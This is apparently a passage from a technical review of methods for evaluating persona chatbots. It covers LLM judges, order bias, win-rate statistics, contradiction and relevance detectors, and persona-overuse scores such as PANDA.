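A judge who reads the reference can accept a good reply that is worded differently. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoSER*, built a role-play test on this idea using dialogue from 771 well-known books. The model under test receives a scene, with the characters' profiles and motives, and plays every character in turn. Another model describes what happens around them. An LLM judge, normally GPT-4o, then reads the result together with the book's own conversation and lists the flaws, giving each a severity $v$ from 1 to 5. The score is

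$$s = 100 - 5\sum v + 1.5\,n$$

where $n$ is the number of turns. The last term is there because longer conversations collect more flaws.

The judge gives this score separately for four qualities, with no separate score for relevance. "Storyline quality" covers natural flow and logic, so it is close to coherence, and "character fidelity" is close to persona consistency. "Anthropomorphism" covers humanlike behavior. "Storyline consistency" measures whether the characters' feelings and actions match those in the book, so a believable reaction that the novelist didn't choose can lose points.

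To check the judge, Wang and colleagues had three annotators score seven models on 60 scenes. They then left out near-ties and counted how often each automatic method agreed with the annotators about which of two models did better, where random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

| Scoring method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with the original dialogue | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o, without it | 64.3% |
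| DeepSeek-R1, with the original dialogue | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, without it | 77.2% |
| BLEU | 75.3% |
| ROUGE-L | 72.0% |

The original dialogue helped GPT-4o a little and made almost no difference to DeepSeek-R1, which was the better judge. *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026) still uses GPT-4o for this test, both as the judge and as the other speaker.

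The high agreement for BLEU does not necessarily contradict the LAPDOG result, because the two studies tested it on different comparisons. Zhang and Traum looked at single replies from two similar chatbots, while Wang and colleagues compared whole scenes from seven models of very different ability, two of which they had trained on book dialogue. Wang and colleagues' annotators could also see the original conversations, so their scores probably partly reflected how closely each scene matched the book.

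By the published averages, BLEU orders 18 of the 21 pairs of models as the annotators did. Two of the three errors rank CoSER-8B, the smaller of the models trained on books, above GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which the annotators preferred. BLEU also depends heavily on style. GPT-4o's score rose from 5.9 to 12.3 when the scene began with three messages from the book. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to those messages setting the direction and the language. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) gives a typical BLEU of about 2 out of 100 on this test, and explains that valid versions of a scene can differ greatly in wording.

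A reference reply should be more useful when the judge's training data doesn't cover the person the chatbot is imitating. GPT-4o's training data probably covers Elizabeth Bennet, but not a stock-market commentator with a following on a Taiwanese forum. In *From Memory to Behavior* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), chatbots answered followers' comments in the manner of six such commentators. The judge, GPT-4.1, received the commentator's real reply, along with examples of the facts, speaking style and typical reactions in that commentator's other posts. It deducted points for flaws in much the same way as CoSER's judge. Its average scores correlated moderately with human ratings, at 0.561.

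Human raters and the judge disagreed about one important comparison. The judge consistently scored Peng and colleagues' method above a simpler one that gives the model similar old replies to copy from, but human raters scored the two almost equally, at 3.68 and 3.67 out of 5. Peng and colleagues observed that the simpler method often copies an old reply that doesn't suit the new comment, and argue that the human evaluation was too small to show the difference. They may be right, but the three scores cover facts, style and manner of reacting, and none directly measures whether the reply answers the follower.

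How much a reference helps an LLM judge depends on the instructions for using it. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested eleven LLM judges on general tasks such as following instructions and summarising. Without a reference, the judges chose the same answer as people 73.7% of the time. With a reference, agreement was 74.0% and 74.8% for two earlier prompts that gave little guidance on using it, and 79.1% for a prompt with detailed guidance.

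That prompt would need changes for use with personas. It tells the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference, so a joke or a persona fact would count against a reply whenever the reference is neutral. *MIRROR* (2026), on adapting text to its user, suggests an alternative. Its judge scores coherence, faithfulness, fluency and relevance without a reference, and compares content and style with the user's own text in a separate step. For a persona chatbot, this would keep a difference in style from lowering the relevance score.

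### Running a side-by-side comparison

When the judge picks the better of the new reply and the reference reply, the new reply doesn't have to resemble the reference. The procedure then has to ensure that the judge bases the choice on the replies themselves.

Both systems should first answer the same message, given the same conversation history and supplied facts. This works for single replies, but whole conversations soon diverge. *ACTOR* (2026) compares models that start from the same scene. In one version, the characters keep describing almost the same handshake instead of discussing the design of a dome, while in another they get as far as asking about its shape. A judge can say which conversation is better, but by the fifth message the two models are replying to different messages.

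A chatbot's results also depend on who it talks to. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, asked people to choose between speakers in pairs of complete conversations. One chatbot lost 57% of its comparisons with the strongest chatbot when both had talked to people, but 82% when each had talked to a copy of itself, because the weaker chatbot's conversations with itself quickly deteriorated.

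The judge must not know which system wrote which reply. Names are easy to remove, but replies tend to reveal the persona. If one reply is a dry remark about gulls and the other plainly suggests lunch, anyone can guess which chatbot had the gloomy persona. Hiding identities therefore prevents favouritism towards a company or a model, but the judge may still favour a persona's traits.

The order of the replies can also decide the result, especially with an LLM judge. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models judge 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges could not call a tie, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most stable judge and 53% for the least stable. The direction of the bias varies. Earlier studies mostly found a preference for the first answer, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude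 Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 of the 908 pairs where order affected its verdict.

Putting the replies in random order stops such a bias from consistently helping one system. Showing each pair in both orders also reveals how large the bias is. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) gives a simple way to calculate it. The judge's verdict runs from +2, if the reply in first place is much better, to −2, if the one in second place is. With $v_1$ as the verdict when the new reply comes first and $v_2$ as the verdict when it comes second,

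$$q = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2}$$

Here $q$ is the judge's preference for the new reply and $b$ is its preference for whichever reply is shown first. If the judge calls the first reply slightly better both times, then $q = 0$ and $b = 1$, so the verdicts contain no information about the replies. If the verdicts are +2 and 0, then $q$ and $b$ are both 1, so the judge prefers the new reply. The method assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, which is only roughly true.

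A test for order bias should use the actual pairs of persona replies, not just two identical replies. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), the judges called every pair of identical plain answers a tie, but order affected their verdicts when only one answer displayed citations. A joke or a catchphrase might have the same effect.

Researchers also need a rule for ties before they see the results. They can force a choice, count a tie as half a win for each side, or leave ties out. A common rule for LLM judges is to count a pair as a tie if the verdict changes when the order of the replies is swapped. This is cautious, but it groups a judge that finds no difference and answers "equal" in both orders with one that always picks the first reply and so hasn't really compared them. It is better to report the number of "equal" verdicts and the number of verdicts that changed with the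 order separately.

Finally, each question should cover one quality. *Operation Veja* (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which of two dialogues was "more in-character, consistent, and believable" for a fictional neuroscientist. In one case, the model immediately rejected a dialogue because the character isn't known to speak Chinese. That reason concerns a persona fact and doesn't show which dialogue made more sense. Separate questions would be "Which reply better answers the last message?", "Which reply makes more sense?" and "Which reply contradicts the character's profile?", with "neither" as an option for the last.

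### How ACUTE-Eval chose its questions

Small changes in a question's wording can affect how well judges agree. Li and colleagues tried thirteen questions asking which speaker was more engaging, interesting, human or knowledgeable. For each task, they picked one pair of conversations in which judges should clearly prefer a person to a weak, repetitive chatbot, and collected about 20 answers to each question. They kept the wording with the highest agreement.

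For interest, agreement was highest (86.7%) when judges were asked to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to say which was the interesting one. Agreement was only 69.6% for the reverse question, "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" For engagement, the best question was "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", with 87.5% agreement.

With 20 answers per question, a gap between 70% and 87% could easily be luck. Li and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement doesn't guarantee that people understand a question as intended. The losing chatbot in these trials repeated itself, so a question could do well simply because it made people notice repetition. None of the thirteen questions asks about relevance, coherence or faithfulness. To compare persona chatbots on these qualities, researchers would have to repeat the trials with new questions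 and with pairs in which the weaker reply is, for example, fluent but off topic.

Their other checks carry over more easily. Each worker's first comparison had a known right answer, and the researchers excluded workers who got it wrong or never gave a reason for a choice. They limited how many pairs one person could judge. They also compared a chatbot with itself, and the results were close to 50–50, as expected.

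### Reading a win rate

Suppose a persona chatbot wins 58 of 100 comparisons on relevance. If the judges really had no preference, each comparison would be like tossing a coin. The probability of a result at least this lopsided in either direction would be

$$p = 2\sum_{k=58}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{100} \approx 0.13$$

This is well above the usual limit of 0.05, so 58 wins are not good evidence of a difference. The true win rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 68%. With 100 comparisons, it would take 61 wins to get below 0.05. With 200, the same 58% win rate (116 wins) would be enough. A study would need about 300 comparisons, not counting ties, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 58%.

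Detecting smaller differences takes far more comparisons. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, calculate that it takes 617 comparisons, not counting ties, to detect a true win rate of 55% and 153 to detect one of 60%. Their test is one-sided, which makes it slightly easier to pass.

The calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent. Showing 100 pairs in both orders produces 200 verdicts but only 100 comparisons, and ten replies from one conversation provide less information than ten from different conversations.

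A win rate also means little unless readers know the rival and the judge. In Wang and colleagues' automatic evaluation, CoSER-70B had a win rate of 64% against GPT-3.5 and 49% against GPT-4o. When people scored seven models, CoSER-70B had a win rate of 87% against the other six, and GPT-4o's was 47%.

### Choosing the rival

For a persona chatbot, the choice of rival largely determines what the result can show. There are four obvious candidates.

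| Rival | What a win can mean | What a loss can mean |
|---|---|---|
| A human reply | The chatbot did better than this particular person | The model is weak, the persona did harm, or the judges prefer the person's style |
| The same model without the persona | The persona improved the reply, or the judges enjoy the trait | The persona made the reply worse, or the judges dislike the trait |
| A reply with the same trait from another system | This system combines the trait with good replies more successfully | The other system does so |
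| A deliberately damaged reply | The judges notice this kind of damage | The judges miss it, or care more about something else |

Human replies vary in quality as a standard for comparison. The original speakers in the LAPDOG study averaged 3.96 out of 5. Most were paid strangers typing short lines, and a current model might outscore them just by writing more, unless the researchers adjust for length and style. Dialogue by novelists is harder to beat. When DeepSeek-R1 scored scenes with the originals unlabelled, the real book dialogue got 85.1 and GPT-4o's version got 76.2, though the books are famous enough that the judge may have recognised them.

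A near-tie with people can also hide a weakness, because a chatbot can be pleasant to talk to without answering the question. In ACUTE-Eval, people beat a poly-encoder by only 53% to 47% when judges chose whom they would prefer for a long conversation. Ji and colleagues later found that this type of chatbot's on-topic scores fell sharply when they gave it a persona.

The same model without the persona is the closest thing to a controlled experiment, because only the persona changes. The trouble is that a judge's preference has two sources. As a rough model,

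$$d = q + t$$

where $d$ is the judge's overall preference for the persona reply, $q$ is the difference in quality and $t$ is how much the judge likes or dislikes the trait. The comparison reveals only $d$. If a gloomy reply loses to a neutral one, it may have failed to answer the question ($q$ is negative), or it may have answered perfectly well and depressed the judge ($t$ is negative). The error can go the other way too, when a funny reply wins although the joke has replaced the answer.

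If the reference reply has the same trait, the judge's liking or dislike of that trait affects both replies and roughly cancels out. This makes it a good way to compare, say, a prompted gloomy chatbot with a steered one. It only works if the two are about equally gloomy, so researchers should check that the chatbots' trait scores match. It also can't show how much the persona worsened the replies, because two gloomy chatbots that are equally bad at staying on topic will split the wins evenly.

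A deliberately damaged reply tests the judge more than the chatbot. Li and colleagues' opening comparison and Ji and colleagues' broken chatbot both tested judges this way, but their faults were so obvious that only careless workers would miss them. A test for persona dialogue should damage only one quality. In the example of the baker and the seaside town, the reply about loaves fails only on relevance, and the reply about swimming fails only on the persona facts. A judge who picks the loaves reply when asked which one answers better is favouring fit with the persona, so that judge's relevance verdicts are unusable.

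Very strong and very weak rivals are also less useful when researchers rank several chatbots by comparing each with the same rival. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried 22 models as the common rival on 750 general prompts. The strongest, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of them, so those comparisons did not distinguish between the others. Mid-strength rivals gave the rankings closest to those from comparing every pair of models. For one or two chatbots, Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise comparing them directly, or with a natural baseline if there is one.

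The baseline for measuring a persona's effect is the same model without the persona. Asking judges which reply better answers the last message, rather than which is better overall, should reduce the influence of their taste. Researchers can test this by pairing a gloomy reply that answers the question with a cheerful one that doesn't. If judges still choose the cheerful reply, their dislike of gloom is affecting their judgments of relevance, and a gloomy persona's loss to the baseline can't count as evidence that the persona led the chatbot off topic.

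## Automatic detection of contradictory and irrelevant replies

A program that looks for one specific fault should depend less on taste than a judge who picks a favourite reply, and it can check thousands of replies with little effort. Contradiction detectors compare a reply with the persona or earlier messages. Irrelevance detectors estimate whether a reply could plausibly come next in the conversation.

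### Entailment, contradiction and neither

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral about another. Sentence A entails sentence B if B is true whenever A is. A contradicts B if they can't both be true, and is neutral about B if B could be true or false when A is true. "I walk my two dogs every morning" entails "I have two dogs", contradicts "I have no pets" and is neutral about "I work nights in a bakery".

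*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to PersonaChat. Crowdworkers reduced each persona sentence to a triple, such as (I, have pet, dog), and software attached the same triple to messages that mentioned the same thing. Sentences with the same triple formed entailing pairs. To create contradictions, the researchers paired sentences with conflicting triples, such as one describing the speaker as short and another as tall, or changed a number, so that three sisters became four. Greetings and remarks unrelated to any persona sentence counted as neutral. This produced 310,110 training pairs without hand-labelling each one.

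"Contradiction" is used loosely here to mean that the same character is unlikely to say both sentences, such as "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor." When crowdworkers checked the automatic labels in the test set, about a quarter of the pairs failed to get two votes out of three for their label, as did about a third of the contradictions made by swapping one item for another. The best classifier matched 88.2% of the original labels and 92.5% of those that passed the check. A classifier trained on sentences about images matched only 47% of the labels that passed, so a general-purpose detector may do badly on chat.

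### Turning the labels into a score

Lin, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents via Meta-Learning*, used the Dialogue NLI data to train a classifier, and defined a consistency score for a reply $u$ and persona facts $p_1$ to $p_m$:

$$C(u) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{NLI}(u, p_j)$$

The NLI score is 1 if the reply entails the persona fact, 0 if the reply is neutral and −1 if it contradicts the fact. The table applies this to one of the baker's persona facts from the seaside example, "I never learned to swim". The other speaker has asked what to do with a free Saturday.

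| Reply | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Hire a rowing boat, but take a life jacket. I always do, because I can't swim." | entails | 1 |
| "Walk along the beach in the morning, then have lunch in town and look round the shops." | neutral | 0 |
| "Go for a swim in the sea. I swim a mile every morning and it sets me up for the day." | contradicts | −1 |

The off-topic remark about baking four hundred loaves a night is also neutral about swimming, so it gets 0, the same as the sensible suggestion of a walk and lunch. The classifier can't distinguish these two replies because it receives only the reply and the persona fact, not the question. Adding the baker's other persona facts makes the scoring worse, because it then favors replies that overuse the persona. The loaves remark entails "I work nights in a bakery" and rises to 1, while the suggestion of a walk and lunch stays at 0.

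Adding up the labels can also hide a contradiction. *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025), which averages the score over whole dialogues, gives two example sets of labels for five persona facts. The first set, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, adds up to 1. The second, 1, 1, 1, −1, 0, adds up to 2, even though its −1 marks the only contradiction in either set. Reporting the share of replies that contradict a persona fact separately from the share that restate one would avoid this.

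Human-written replies averaged only 0.33 in Lin and colleagues' test because people often say nothing about their persona. A chatbot that averages 1 therefore probably talks about itself too much, and is not three times as consistent as a person. *Generating Personalized Dialogue via Multi-Task Meta-Learning* (2021) warns that training a model too strongly to reproduce its persona would produce consistent but largely incoherent replies.

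Lin and colleagues consider the score meaningful because it agreed with human raters, but the agreement was only partial. Human-written replies ranked first on both measures, and Lin and colleagues' own method ranked second, with 0.20 on the score and 0.197 from the raters. A model with a written persona scored higher than one fine-tuned on the character's other conversations (0.07 against 0.00), but the raters gave the persona model a lower rating (0.011 against 0.038). The raters also used 1 for consistent, 0 for neutral and −1 for contradictory, so their ratings shared the score's main weakness.

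*Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) still scores replies with a classifier that compares each reply with each persona fact. The classifier was 84.1% accurate on PersonaChat. If its errors were independent, it would label all five facts of a typical persona correctly for only about 42% of replies. The true figure depends on how many reply-fact pairs are easy to label, but the score for a single reply is unreliable.

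### Contradictions of earlier messages

A chatbot can also contradict what it wrote earlier. To train detectors for this, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) created the DECODE dataset in *I like fish, especially dolphins*. Crowdworkers continued existing conversations so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had already written. They produced 17,713 such conversations, and the researchers added an equal number without contradictions. For the development and test sets, the researchers kept only contradictions that three other workers had confirmed.

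Nie and colleagues compared two designs. One gives the classifier the whole conversation at once. The other pairs the last message, $u_n$, with each earlier message by the same speaker, $u_i$, and keeps the highest probability of contradiction:

$$\hat{y} = \max_{u_i \in S} f(u_i, u_n)$$

$S$ is the set of that speaker's earlier messages, and $f$ is the classifier's estimate for one pair. The detector reports a contradiction if the result is above 0.5.

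| Accuracy on | Whole conversation at once | One pair at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions that crowdworkers wrote | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| Conversations between people and chatbots | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Conversations without the contradicted messages | 34.4% | 78.4% |

For the last row, the researchers deleted the messages that the final message contradicted, so the correct answer was always "no contradiction". The whole-conversation detector still reported a contradiction about two thirds of the time. It had evidently learned superficial features of the contradictions crowdworkers write, which is why it did so well on the first test but poorly on chatbots.

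Even the better design raises many false alarms in ordinary use. Half of the conversations in the chatbot test ended in a contradiction, but only about 4% of all the chatbots' messages were contradictory. The share of alarms that are correct, known as precision, depends heavily on this base rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

$\pi$ is the share of messages that are contradictory (0.043), $r$ is the share of those that the detector catches (0.743), and $f$ is now the share of other messages that it flags by mistake, which works out at about 0.105. Precision is then 24%, so about three in four alarms are false. If half the messages were contradictory, the same error rates would give a precision of 88%.

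Across chatbots, the detector's average score correlated at 0.81 with the rate of contradictions that people found. This average can therefore help rank chatbots, even though the detector is unreliable on single messages.

If developers also use the detector to improve the chatbot, it can greatly understate how many replies are contradictory. Nie and colleagues had BlenderBot, a chatbot from 2020, produce 40 possible replies and used the detector to reorder them. The share of chosen replies that the detector flagged fell from 29.0% to 1.1%, but the share that people judged contradictory fell only from 31.8% to 25.6%. Most of the remaining contradictions were ones the detector missed.

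Comparing pairs also ignores everything the other speaker has written. It would pass the advice to take the car, because only the other speaker mentioned that the car had been sold. More recent measures make similar comparisons. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a line agrees with the persona prompt ("prompt-to-line" consistency) and with other lines ("line-to-line" consistency).

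### Checking a reply sentence by sentence

Traits need a different kind of check, because no single fact settles whether someone is an introvert. An overall rating of a text can also hide sudden changes within it. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two short texts in which GPT-4o, playing a persona that is neither extroverted nor introverted, writes about its day. One describes a steady, ordinary day, while the other alternates between delight in company and a wish to be alone. Both average out to neutral, but only the first is in character.

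Shin and colleagues therefore split each text into sentences. GPT-4o scores each sentence from 1 to 5 for the trait, and the researchers leave out sentences that show no sign of it. Their accuracy measure is the share of the remaining sentences that fall in the intended third of the scale. They measure consistency within a text as

$$\text{IC} = 1 - \frac{2\sigma}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the sentence scores and $s_{\max} - s_{\min}$ is the length of the scale, here 4. Sentences that score 5, 1, 5 and 1 have a standard deviation of 2, so IC is 0. Four sentences that all score 5 have an IC of 1, even if the persona is an introvert, which is why the accuracy measure is needed as well. The steady text gets 1 on both measures, and the other gets 0 for accuracy and 0.06 for consistency. A third measure compares the spread of scores when the model answers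 the same prompt repeatedly.

When GPT-4o played traits such as agreeable and conscientious, 93% to 98% of its sentences were in character. For their opposites, such as disagreeable and careless, this fell to 82% in interviews and 43% in social media posts. Personas between the two extremes did worst, at 40% in interviews and 19% in posts. Shin and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences had pushed the model towards socially desirable traits. If so, a developer who tests an unpleasant character only with direct questions about its personality will overestimate how well the model plays it.

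To check the scoring, six annotators judged which sentence showed more of a trait in 250 pairs whose automatic scores differed. The rank correlation between their judgments and GPT-4o's scores was 0.67 to 0.76, depending on the trait, which means the two agreed on the order of roughly 84% to 88% of pairs. This is good evidence that higher scores indicate more of a trait, but it doesn't show how often the method wrongly marks a sentence as out of character.

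Shin and colleagues acknowledge that scoring sentences separately can lose the context of the whole reply, and that their method can miss a change within a sentence. A detector may also take irony literally and report a contradiction, for example when a character who can't swim says "Oh yes, I'm practically an Olympic swimmer". Metaphor and dialect could cause similar errors. If a character has two dogs, a detector might read "My flat is a zoo" as a claim to have more animals, and it might read "I ain't never had no dog" as a claim to have had one. Shin and colleagues report agreement for each personality trait, not for these ways of speaking, so the size of the problem is unknown. A developer testing a dry or humorous persona should have people read a sample of the flagged sentences, because that persona is supposed to produce irony.

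### Telling the real next message from another one

None of these methods checks whether a reply answers the last message. One way to do so is to train a classifier to distinguish the real next message in a conversation from one drawn at random. This requires no human ratings, because any collection of conversations records which message came next. USR (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020), one of the measures that Ji and colleagues compared with their ratings, includes such a classifier and scores each reply by the probability that it is the real one.

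On PersonaChat, this score correlated at 0.56 with people's ratings of how well a reply continued the conversation. Ratings from pairs of people correlated with each other at 0.61, and the best measure that used a reference reply reached 0.26. On Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations about supplied facts, the advantage was smaller (0.37 against 0.30).

However, the classifier received the persona along with the conversation, and its score correlated even more strongly, at 0.63, with ratings of how well the reply used the persona. A high score can therefore mean that a reply answers the question, fits the persona, or both, so the loaves remark might score well. A classifier that received only the conversation would test relevance better.

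USR also measures how predictable a reply's words are and combines its separate measures into an overall score. On PersonaChat, predictability correlated at only 0.08 with overall quality, and the combined score did no better than the classifier alone (0.47 against 0.48). Mehri and Eskenazi also report that USR ranked the systems exactly as people did. The PersonaChat ranking covered three models and one set of new human replies, and a random ranking of these four would match people's ranking one time in 24.

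Random wrong replies make the classifier's training task too easy. A random message usually concerns a different subject, so the classifier can succeed by checking for related words, without learning whether a reply answers the question. For the seaside question, it could reject a remark about guitars and still accept "The beach was crowded last Saturday", which shares the subject but gives no advice. Adversarial wrong replies, chosen because they are likely to fool the classifier, would force it to learn more than whether the subjects match.

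Welleck and colleagues had a chatbot rank possible replies that included ten random messages and ten that contradicted the persona on the point under discussion. In the test about possessions, the chatbot ranked a contradiction first in 32.5% of cases and a random message first in at most 12.3%. The harder replies here were contradictory rather than irrelevant, but the difference between hard and random replies should also matter when testing for irrelevance.

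A randomly chosen message can also be a good reply. "That sounds great" fits many conversations, so it appears in training both as a real reply and as a wrong one. Mehri and Eskenazi expect the classifier to score such replies at about 0.5. They consider this an advantage because it penalizes dull replies, but it can also make a plain, relevant answer score lower than a more distinctive one.

### Predicting the other speaker's reaction

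FED tries to judge a reply by what the other speaker would probably say next. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, wrote positive and negative follow-ups for eighteen qualities, such as "Wow! Very interesting" and "That's really boring". DialoGPT, a language model trained on Reddit discussions, then estimates how likely each follow-up is:

$$\text{FED} = \sum_i D(c + r, p_i) - \sum_i D(c + r, n_i)$$

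Here $c$ is the conversation, $r$ is the reply, $p_i$ and $n_i$ are the positive and negative follow-ups, and $D$ is the logarithm of the probability that DialoGPT assigns to a follow-up. Suppose there is one positive follow-up, with a $D$ of −14, and one negative follow-up, with a $D$ of −17. The score is 3, so the positive follow-up is about 20 times as likely as the negative one ($e^3 \approx 20$).

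This method works better for some qualities than for others. With the best version of DialoGPT for each quality, scores correlated with human ratings at 0.43 for whether a reply was interesting and 0.52 for whether a conversation covered topics in depth, but at only 0.15 for relevance and 0.12 for consistency. Mehri and Eskenazi explain that Reddit users often react to interesting comments but rarely point out an inconsistency, so DialoGPT had few examples of such complaints to learn from. They also found positive follow-ups less informative, since people may complain that a reply is irrelevant but seldom praise it for being relevant. *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood* (2022) later simplified the method by adding up the log-probabilities of one fixed set of follow-ups.

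FED could also count a persona's traits as faults, because a gloomy but relevant reply might well draw a negative reaction.

### A larger test of the metrics

The early tests of USR and FED covered only a few systems. *ComperDial* (Wakaki, Mitsufuji and colleagues, 2024) collected replies from 97 systems entered in a persona-based chat competition and from two people. Each continued the same 15 conversations at seven points, giving 10,395 replies and 1,485 dialogues. Trained annotators rated them from 1 to 5 for overall human-likeness, using criteria including fluency, coherence and persona consistency. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56 for single replies.

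The table shows how well several metrics matched the annotators' order, both for single replies and for each system's average.

| Metric | Needs a reference reply | Correlation for single replies | Correlation for systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | yes | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| METEOR | yes | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity | yes | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| FED, engagement | no | 0.04 | 0.59 |
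| FED, relevance | no | −0.03 | 0.38 |
| UniEval, a trained evaluator | no | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| CPDScore, with GPT-4 | no | 0.71 | 0.93 |

FED was useless for judging single replies. BLEURT was also unreliable for single replies but ranked systems well, since its errors partly cancel out over each system's 105 replies. Wakaki and colleagues did not test USR on these data.

The best metric is CPDScore, which the researchers developed themselves. It is an LLM judge with instructions based on the annotators' criteria, and the wording of the prompt matters a great deal. A prompt that asked GPT-4 about engagement reached a correlation of only 0.24 for single replies, but 0.68 after the researchers rewrote it to match the annotators' task. CPDScore also did well on the older PersonaChat ratings, with a correlation of up to 0.68, compared with 0.42 to 0.47 for USR.

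These results have two limits. The competition ranked entrants by word overlap, so some may have tuned their systems to raise that score, which could have weakened its correlation with quality. The annotators also gave only a single overall score, so the correlations don't show which metric would detect irrelevant or contradictory replies.

### Relevance, style and invention in one comparison

In *Beyond Simple Personas*, Pal and Traum (2025) scored these qualities separately. They compared four ways of giving a chatbot a detailed character, using questions that museum visitors had asked Sergeant Blackwell, a sarcastic virtual soldier, and Ada and Grace, a pair of virtual guides. Three methods used GPT-4o, one with the character's facts as triples, one with a written summary of the character, and one with the character's answers to the three most similar past questions. The fourth used NPCEditor,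 an older program that picks from lines the character's writers had prepared.

Google's Gemini rated relevance and persona alignment on scales up to 5. Persona alignment is how well a reply fits the character's style and personality. Lynx, a hallucination detector, scored entailment from 0 to 1, where a higher score means fewer claims unsupported by the character's known lines. There is no separate hallucination score. Each cell gives the result for Blackwell, then for the guides.

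| Method | Relevance | Persona alignment | Entailment | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 4.53, 4.67 | 3.65, 3.85 | 0.73, 0.87 | 204, 220 |
| Summary | 4.46, 4.53 | 3.85, 3.98 | 0.54, 0.81 | 252, 430 |
| Similar past answers | 4.35, 4.41 | 3.94, 4.00 | 0.36, 0.77 | 342, 489 |
| Prepared lines | 3.46, 3.29 | 4.18, 4.04 | – | – |

For both sets of characters, the ranking by persona alignment is the exact reverse of the ranking by relevance. Some of the differences between the three GPT-4o methods are too small to be significant, and a second measure of relevance ranked those methods differently. Both measures agree that the prepared lines have low relevance, so that result is much clearer. A line can sound like the character without answering the visitor. The alignment scores also need careful interpretation, because even lines by the character's own writers averaged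 only 4.18 and 4.04 out of 5.

Pal and Traum credit the triples with reducing hallucination. That may be right, but the triples also produced the shortest replies, which have less room for unsupported claims. When a visitor asked which twin was older, the triples version replied that it did not have that information, although the writers had prepared a joke about Grace's program finishing twenty minutes earlier. Such a refusal makes no false claim about the character but leaves the question unanswered.

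Lynx also penalises harmless inventions. In the version with similar past answers, Blackwell replied to a question about Thanksgiving by saying that the food was pretty good. Pal and Traum count this as a hallucination because nothing in the character's lines supports it, but they don't cite any line that it contradicts. Such a strict standard makes sense for a museum guide describing an exhibit, but it would count much of a character's ordinary small talk as an error.

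## Replies that use persona facts where they do not belong

Real chatbots also overuse persona facts, like the invented baker who made an off-topic remark about loaves. In *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*, Shin, Lee and Lim gave the language model Llama 3.1 a character whose favourite hobby is knitting. When the other speaker asked about knitting, the model also mentioned tattoos, an irrelevant detail from another persona fact. When the researchers had the model reason step by step before replying, it brought up shopping, another irrelevant persona fact, in both its reasoning and its reply.

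The opposite fault is persona underuse, where a reply leaves out a persona fact that the message calls for. If someone asks this character about hobbies, the reply should probably mention knitting.

### PANDA's overuse score

*PANDA* (Kim, Koo and Lim, 2024) was the first systematic attempt to measure persona overuse. It draws on two of the philosopher Paul Grice's principles, that speakers in a cooperative conversation stay relevant and that they say no more than they need to. A reply is "off-topic" if it uses a persona fact on a topic that the other speaker's last message doesn't touch on. It has an "excess of quantity" if it uses more facts on a shared topic than that message does.

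The researchers sorted the persona facts in a sample of PersonaChat into 14 topics, such as occupations, possessions and food. They then had GPT-4o mark which facts appeared in the last message and in the reply, running it three times and keeping the majority answer. These marks matched a human annotator's exactly in 89% of cases. In one of the errors, GPT-4o linked a remark about "short comings" to a persona fact about short hair.

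Each topic $i$ gets a score

$$s_i = \frac{r_i}{m_i + \epsilon}\,\ln w_i$$

where $r_i$ and $m_i$ are the numbers of facts on that topic in the reply and in the message, $\epsilon$ is a very small number that prevents division by zero, and $w_i$ is a penalty that is largest for off-topic facts. If $\bar{s}$ is the average over all topics that appear in either text, the published formula for the overuse score simplifies to

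$$\text{overuse} = \frac{\bar{s}}{1 + \bar{s}}$$

A score near 1 indicates severe overuse. If the reply uses exactly as many facts on each topic as the message does, every $s_i$ is 1 and the overuse score is 0.5. If the reply uses no persona facts, the score is 0, even when the message asked about one directly. A developer who only minimises this score will therefore get a chatbot that never mentions its persona.

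The formula also doesn't seem to match a reported score for off-topic facts. For an off-topic fact, $m_i$ is 0, so the formula divides by $\epsilon$ alone, and a single such fact should push the score almost to 1. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, someone mentions having three sisters who are all nurses, and the model Mistral talks about cooking for its mother and taking its dog for long walks. That reply scores 0.86, so the $\epsilon$ or the code probably differed from the description. ChatGPT's reply, which stays with the sisters and nursing, scores 0.39.

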